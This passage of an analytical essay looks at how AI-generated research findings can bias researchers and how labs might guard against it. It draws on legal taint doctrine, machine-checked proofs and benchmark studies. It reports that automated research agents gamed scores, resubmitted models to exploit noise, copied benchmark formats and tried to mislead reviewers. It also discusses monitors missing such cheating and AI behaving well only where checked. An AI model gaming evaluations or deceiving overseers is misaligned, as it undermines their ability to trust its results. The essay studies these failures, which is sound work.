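The same court took a more workable approach in *United States v. Slough* (2011). In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a private security company, were involved in a shooting at a Baghdad traffic circle that killed 14 Iraqi civilians. The State Department required statements from all 19 members of the team and promised not to use them in a prosecution. The statements leaked to the press, and several guards who later became prosecution witnesses read the news reports. When the government charged five of the guards, the trial judge found that exposure to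 the statements had tainted much of the evidence and dismissed the case.

Judge Williams, writing for the D.C. Circuit, reversed that decision for four of the five defendants. The government had moved to drop the charges against the fifth. The trial judge had thrown out the entire testimony of two exposed guards, although parts of it described things that appeared in neither the compelled statements nor the news. Those parts could hardly have come from the statements, unless the statements had prompted the guards to speak up at all. Williams told the trial court to separate those parts from the rest and to assess the taint for each defendant individually.

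Some of the evidence had more than one possible source. The news reports attributed the claim that the convoy had come under attack to both company representatives and a State Department report based partly on the guards' interviews. One guard, Adam Frost, had kept a journal, which the trial judge excluded because the news reports were "a cause" of his writing it. Williams thought this was the wrong test and that prosecutors could use the journal if Frost would probably have written it anyway. Doyle's reason maintenance program follows similar logic, but it has a list of reasons to consult, whereas a court has to estimate what Frost would have done.

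The court in Williams also ruled that it does not matter if compelled statements influence a prosecutor's decision to charge someone. Courts had disagreed about this kind of influence, which can also affect what prosecutors investigate and how they interpret the evidence. In an earlier case that the D.C. Circuit discusses, a prosecutor had read three volumes of a defendant's testimony without knowing that it was immunized, and another appeals court decided that he could not have wiped it from his mind. The court in Williams was understandably reluctant to have judges make complicated guesses about prosecutors' reasons, but a laboratory can't ignore such influence, because the choice of what to study is one of the things the March findings are most likely to have changed.

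### Records a laboratory could keep

An **exposure log** is the laboratory's version of the Douglass file. It lists who encountered which finding, on what date, and whether they read it in full, heard a summary or worked from it. If the log shows that Dana first read about probe X on 3 March, nothing she wrote on 2 March came from that report. The log can't show how much the report affected her. A missing entry is also only weak evidence that someone wasn't exposed, since people forget remarks they heard over lunch. Walsh's office carefully recorded its own staff's exposure, but the case failed because of its witnesses' exposure. A laboratory should therefore log everyone whose judgement it might later need, including people not involved in running the review.

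A **sealed statement of belief** serves the same purpose as canned testimony. Before the agents deliver anything, each researcher writes down how promising they think the main methods are, which questions they would study next, and why. The coordinator dates the statements and stores them where nobody can edit them. Joel's first estimate in the staged review was similar but covered only one claim, while these statements would cover the whole field.

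Suppose Dana rated method Y at 6 out of 10 in her February statement and rates it at 4 in June. The laboratory knows how far her opinion fell, but not why. The March findings may have lowered it, or she may have seen a sound experiment in April in which method Y did badly.

An unchanged rating would not prove much either. If a good experiment in April should have raised her rating from 6 to 8, but the March findings kept it at 6, her two statements would still match. The match would show that she held the opinion before the findings existed, but not that she still held it for independent reasons.

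The laboratory can learn more by comparing topics. In an invented example, every researcher has been exposed, and they all rate method Y and three methods the findings don't cover, once in February and again in June. The average rating of method Y falls by 2 points, while the average for the others falls by 0.5. The extra 1.5 points is a rough estimate of how much the findings changed the group's opinion, provided nothing else specific to method Y affected its ratings in those months. This comparison doesn't require unexposed people, but the laboratory can't use it to work out how much to correct Dana's rating in particular.

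Wald's objection about recording everything in advance also applies to sealed statements. Nobody had heard of probe X in February, so nobody could have sealed an opinion of it. A broader entry, such as a 40 percent chance that any probe can reliably detect lying, would help a little. Monthly updates would cover more topics, but the agents' earlier work might partly influence each new set of statements.

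Finally, Dana can write a **line-by-line account** of what supports her conclusion. For each reason, she records where it came from and applies the test from *Slough*, whether she would have had it without the March findings. Her case against funding method Y might look like this:

| Dana's reason | Where it came from | Would she have it without the March findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Method Y misses many lies in long conversations | Her own experiment in January, which her sealed statement cites | Yes |
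| Probe X does the same job better | A March finding, since withdrawn | No |
| Method Y is slow to use | Two users, whom she asked in April because a March finding had criticised its speed | Probably not |
| The field is moving on from method Y | She can't remember | Unknown |

The recommendation to end the funding can still rely on the January experiment, but not on the claim about probe X. The impression that the field is moving on should carry no weight until someone finds evidence for it. The remaining evidence may or may not justify ending the funding, but everyone can see what the recommendation is based on.

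An account like this can show that a conclusion has untainted support, but not that Dana weighed that support fairly or listed everything relevant. She may remember method Y's failures more readily than its successes, and produce a one-sided case even though every source is untainted. The account may also be a rationalisation of a conclusion she had already reached. A colleague could reduce these problems by adding the best evidence for method Y from before March and questioning Dana about each line. The colleague is exposed too, but has less reason to defend Dana's account.

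It would also be sensible for one person to separate the tainted reasons from the clean ones and another to decide what to do with the clean ones, because someone who badly wants to reach a decision about method Y may be too generous about which reasons count as clean. In *United States v. De Diego*, the appeals court similarly said that a judge at a taint hearing only separates the tainted evidence from the untainted, and that the prosecutor decides whether to proceed with the rest.

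### Where the comparison breaks down

Courts apply such a strict rule to protect a right. Gesell had thought that refreshing a witness's memory was acceptable as long as the testimony remained truthful. The D.C. Circuit replied that Kastigar is about "use," not "truth," so evidence that came from North was forbidden even if it was accurate.

A laboratory has no reason to be that strict. A discredited report led Dana to ask two users about method Y's speed, so a court would probably exclude what she learned. But if the method is slow, her colleagues should want to know. Their concern should be that she asked only about method Y, and they can address it by asking people who use probes the same question.

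Researchers can also often repeat the observation, which a witness to a 1986 meeting cannot do. A laboratory can rerun the January experiment without working out what was in Dana's mind. Rerunning it helps much less with assessing her opinion that method Y has little future.

A court also has to either admit a piece of evidence or exclude it, while a laboratory can give it less weight. An exposed reviewer's endorsement is weaker evidence than a clean reviewer's, as in the earlier example of the two reviewers, but it is still evidence. When everyone is exposed, ignoring such endorsements would leave the laboratory with no expert judgement.

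Courts resolve doubt about taint in the defendant's favour, but a research decision has no defendant. Discarding a sound judgement can also do as much harm as trusting a contaminated one, so it would be a mistake to ignore Dana until she can prove her independence. Requiring proof makes more sense when someone wants to count several exposed people's opinions as separate evidence. If Dana and two colleagues who read the same reports all favour probes, the laboratory can listen to all three, but it should treat their agreement as closer to one opinion than to three unless their sealed statements already agreed in February.

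## For which findings are these precautions worth their cost?

Blind reviews, separate teams and sealed statements take time away from research. That time is probably wasted on a finding that anyone can check conclusively, because the check gives the same answer whatever the checker believes. This is a serious objection to worrying about contamination, and the mathematics of 2026 supports it fairly well.

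### Proofs that overruled the experts

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that this is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm takes roughly 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. As n grows, that exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so it eventually drops below cn however small c is.

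The proof came with a version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

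None of these people would qualify for an unexposed team, but this hardly matters, because readers can check each proof without knowing how its authors found it. Keeping O'Donnell away from OpenAI's paper would only have delayed a clearer explanation.

Such proofs also settled the question when experts had strongly believed the opposite. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note that one of the blog's authors had written two years earlier about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Experts widely believed that the time needed must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The note's reasons for believing this were that many people had failed to find a faster method and that its author just thought so. AI then helped to prove the belief wrong, and the author published the note because it had become so dated.

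A reliable check can outweigh an expert's doubts. Suppose a mathematician gives a claim a 1 percent chance of being true, and a checker accepts every correct proof and one faulty proof in 100,000. If the checker accepts a proof of the claim, the mathematician's odds go from 99 to 1 against to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Someone who started at 80 percent ends up even more certain, but both will now treat the claim as true.

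Some results barely need a checker. The Jacobian conjecture was about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It said that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, which means the map is reversible close to any given point, then the map is reversible as a whole. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. It turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

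- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Starting from (0, 0, −1/4), the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). Starting from (1, −3/2, 13/2), the term 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first line is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two lines are zero. Two different inputs give the same output, so the output doesn't determine the input. The only other check is that the determinant is always −2. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the result with a different proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

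In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude answered that no counterexample had been found. Anyone who believed this could correct the mistake with a few minutes of arithmetic, without first working out how the answer had influenced them.

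### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and from results it has already accepted. People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader thought that bugs in Lean were rare and that someone was more likely to have coded the problem incorrectly. Another pointed out that people who don't know Lean can't tell what they have formalised, which matters more now that AI can write the code for them.

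Suppose the laboratory's agents formally define a lie as a statement that contradicts something the model said earlier, then prove that a monitor catches every lie. Lean accepts the proof. But a model that sticks to one false story never contradicts itself, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Dana might not notice, because she spent a month reading findings that used the same definition.

Blinding takes little effort here, because the reviewer has to judge only the statement and its definitions. The coordinator could give Joel the formal version under a meaningless name and ask him to explain in plain words what it says. If he writes "the monitor catches every self-contradiction", the laboratory has found the problem without asking him to read the proof.

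Stefan Szeider of TU Wien made this kind of comparison for ETH, although not blind. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the refutation paper gives. So the machine check establishes that ETH is false, but not the exact speed stated in that paper.

Szeider also calculated that the algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), which is far more than any computer could store. Someone who heard that ETH was false and concluded that 3-SAT had become easier in practice would have drawn a false conclusion from a correct proof. Researchers had also used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. In Doyle's terms, those conclusions have lost a reason and may now be "out", but Computational Complexity notes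 that they may still be true.

A proof can also be correct before anyone fully understands it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation of ETH, has a label indicating that humans understand "some parts." In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an OpenAI proof extending his work is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but says he needs time to digest it.

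Explaining the Jacobian counterexample took a different kind of work from checking it. Tao rebuilt it from the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different factors can be split in three ways into one factor and the product of the other two, which is why three inputs can lead to one output. Even then, he had no completely satisfying geometric explanation for one crucial step. A laboratory can rely on a proved theorem without such an explanation, but deciding what to study because of it is a judgement call, in which people's existing beliefs matter again.

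Fortnow reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result about a variant of the equations of fluid flow because Lean had not finished checking it. Waiting may be the best precaution for a result like this. If a check takes a day, keeping the finding private until then has very little downside and prevents anyone from reading an unvetted version.

### What a higher score settles

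Most of the laboratory's findings will be less certain than a proof, and many will be claims that a method improved a benchmark score. Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner 2026), is an example of such work at its best.

For each of ten failures, such as deception or flattering the user, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small model out of it. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one GPU. The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

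(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 percent, for example, has achieved half of the possible improvement. The study combined the gains on different benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favours consistent gains. Gains of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4, and a gain of 0.8 on one benchmark with none on another gives zero. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

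For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison doesn't show that the agents are better alignment researchers than people, because the human researchers had one attempt and could not improve their ideas after seeing a score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the abilities test scored above zero. An agent whose first method had the same problem could try again.

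Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods all deserved a score of 20, and measurement noise had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest measured score would typically be around 28. For these reasons, the researchers present the human comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest.

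In the study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But both groups began by reading a survey of published research, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas. When the researchers removed the survey in a single test run, the score fell by nearly nine points.

Most of the agents also settled on the same approaches. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Someone who read all of those methods might conclude that nothing else works, although the agents had hardly tried anything else. The findings could therefore contaminate a reader's beliefs even if every score is correct.

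Monitors flagged and excluded 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score from noise. In ten, it had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

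The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. If it caught half of the cheating, the real share would be nearly 5 percent. The monitor used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have shared some of their blind spots. The researchers also say that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Still, results on the benchmark that the agents never saw and on a separate set of simulated conversations give good reason to think the main improvements were real.

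A benchmark can show whether a method raised a model's score on that test, but a higher score does not establish that the model will deceive people less in real use. Chen and colleagues call their tests "only proxies" for this. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

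A summary's wording can hide these limits. The blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and describes the judge as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human." The paper's title specifies "well-characterized" failures and omits "reliably." A reader could easily remember the blog's broader claim and later apply it to failures that nobody knows how to measure.

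Blinding the scoring would achieve little here, because software already does most of the scoring. The laboratory should be more careful about the human decisions around the score. Joel could choose the benchmarks before reading about the agents' methods, and write down what he could and could not conclude from a high score. Someone could then retest the winning method on new examples, which would also correct for the luck involved in picking the highest of 150 measurements.

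### When people have to judge the argument

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what it implies, but new experiments and formal proofs tend to expose mistakes. Experiments and proofs don't help much in conceptual research, so people mostly have to think the argument through. His examples include philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

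His optimism applies to the empirical parts of alignment research, where researchers can make a model misbehave in a controlled setting, propose an explanation and test its predictions. He also expects automated empirical research to improve the methods for evaluating everything else, for example by finding out when AI assistance helps people spot bad arguments. That seems reasonable, but agents may produce a lot of conceptual work before those better methods exist.

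Suppose the laboratory's agents argue that their honesty test will still work on models far more capable than any that exist today. Nobody can test this claim yet. Joel could evaluate the output by looking for gaps in the argument, or evaluate the process by asking how reliable these agents are on questions like this. In Carlsmith's example, a reader who can't follow the physics in a string theory textbook can still consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

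Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it, so the detail would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a careful-looking argument from a colleague is some evidence of careful thought, but an AI might produce an equally careful-looking argument for a false conclusion. Carlsmith also notes that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, but may not have such evidence about an AI.

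Carlsmith describes one way to evaluate the process, which is to train an AI on problems at one level of difficulty and test it on harder ones, to estimate how it would do on still harder problems that people can't check. This method fails if the AI deliberately behaves well only where people can check it.

Contamination can also affect judgements of the process. If Dana has just watched AI models refute ETH, she may be more inclined to trust a similar model's essay about honesty tests. The proof is evidence of general ability, but Lean would have rejected a proof with a missing step, and an essay with the same flaw can still persuade her.

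Blinding and separate teams help most here, because a reviewer's judgement is often the only check, but they are also hardest to use here. Joel can't assess the argument without reading it. If an unexposed team disagrees with him, there may be no experiment to show who is right, and Carlsmith points out that experts already disagree about which human alignment research is good. But mistakes can also do much more harm. Carlsmith says people can usually try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, whereas a flaw in a safety case might allow a catastrophe before anyone finds it.

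### An invented cost calculation

A calculation can help the laboratory decide when a blind review is worthwhile. Suppose one in five findings is false, and a blind review makes an exposed reviewer endorse findings at the same invented rates as the clean reviewer in the earlier example. The exposed reviewer then endorses 10 percent of false findings instead of 40 percent, and 90 percent of true ones instead of 95 percent.

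For each finding reviewed, blinding prevents 0.20 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.06 false acceptances. It also loses 0.80 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.04 true acceptances. The expected benefit per finding is therefore:

0.06L − 0.04V − C

Here L is the cost of accepting a false finding, V is the value of accepting a true one, and C is the extra cost of the blind review. Suppose a false acceptance wastes 40 days of research, a true one saves 10 days and the blind review takes an extra day. The benefit is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1, or one day per finding. Small changes to these assumptions can reverse the answer:

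| What changes | Days saved by avoiding false acceptances | Days lost by rejecting true findings | Extra review days | Net benefit in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Only 5% of findings are false | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.9 |
| A false acceptance wastes 10 days | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.8 |
| A true acceptance saves 40 days | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Blinding lowers endorsement of false findings only to 30% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
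| A false acceptance wastes 400 days | 24.0 | 0.4 | 1 | 22.6 |

Blinding saves almost nothing for a proof in Lean. If an exposed reviewer would accept 0.5 percent of false results after the machine check and a blind reviewer 0.1 percent, blinding prevents only 0.0008 false acceptances per finding. Even if blinding never caused a true result to be rejected, each false acceptance would have to waste 1,250 days to justify one day of blind review per finding. Comparing the formal statement with its intended meaning might take an hour, which is much easier to justify.

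The last row of the table better fits a conceptual claim that changes the laboratory's whole research plan. The next experiment may expose a false claim about a benchmark, but a mistaken view of what to study could go unnoticed for a year. The laboratory should therefore blind the review of such a conceptual claim even if it expects blinding to work poorly. If blinding lowered the endorsement of false claims only from 40 to 35 percent, it would take 1.4 days and still save 4.

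The cost of review also depends on who does it. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, while one person's eight-hour day costs $1,200. If a person spent a full day on a blind review of each of 150 methods, the total would be $180,000. It makes more sense to use the benchmark to eliminate most of the methods and have people review the few that might change what the laboratory does.

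An unexposed team takes much more researcher time than a single review. Six people working 20 days a month use 120 researcher-days. If a mistaken plan would waste three months of work by all 40 staff, about 2,400 researcher-days, a month of the team's time would break even if it made that mistake five percentage points less likely. The team could also do useful research in the meantime, so the time lost is probably less than 120 days. For a question that affects only one experiment, the laboratory would be better off repeating the experiment.

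The calculation has the same weakness as the reviews, since people have to supply the numbers. If Dana still trusts the agents, she may assume that only 5 percent of their findings are false and conclude from the table that blinding isn't worthwhile. If she keeps the other original assumptions, blinding breaks even when 12 percent are false.

The laboratory could thoroughly check a random sample instead of relying on Dana's estimate. If four of 20 findings were false, the best estimate would be 20 percent, but the true share could plausibly be from about 6 to 44 percent. That range includes the break-even point, so the laboratory still would not know whether to blind every review. It would know enough to blind the reviews of claims whose failure could waste 400 days, since blinding those is worthwhile even if only 2 percent of the findings are false, provided blinding works as well as the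 example assumes.
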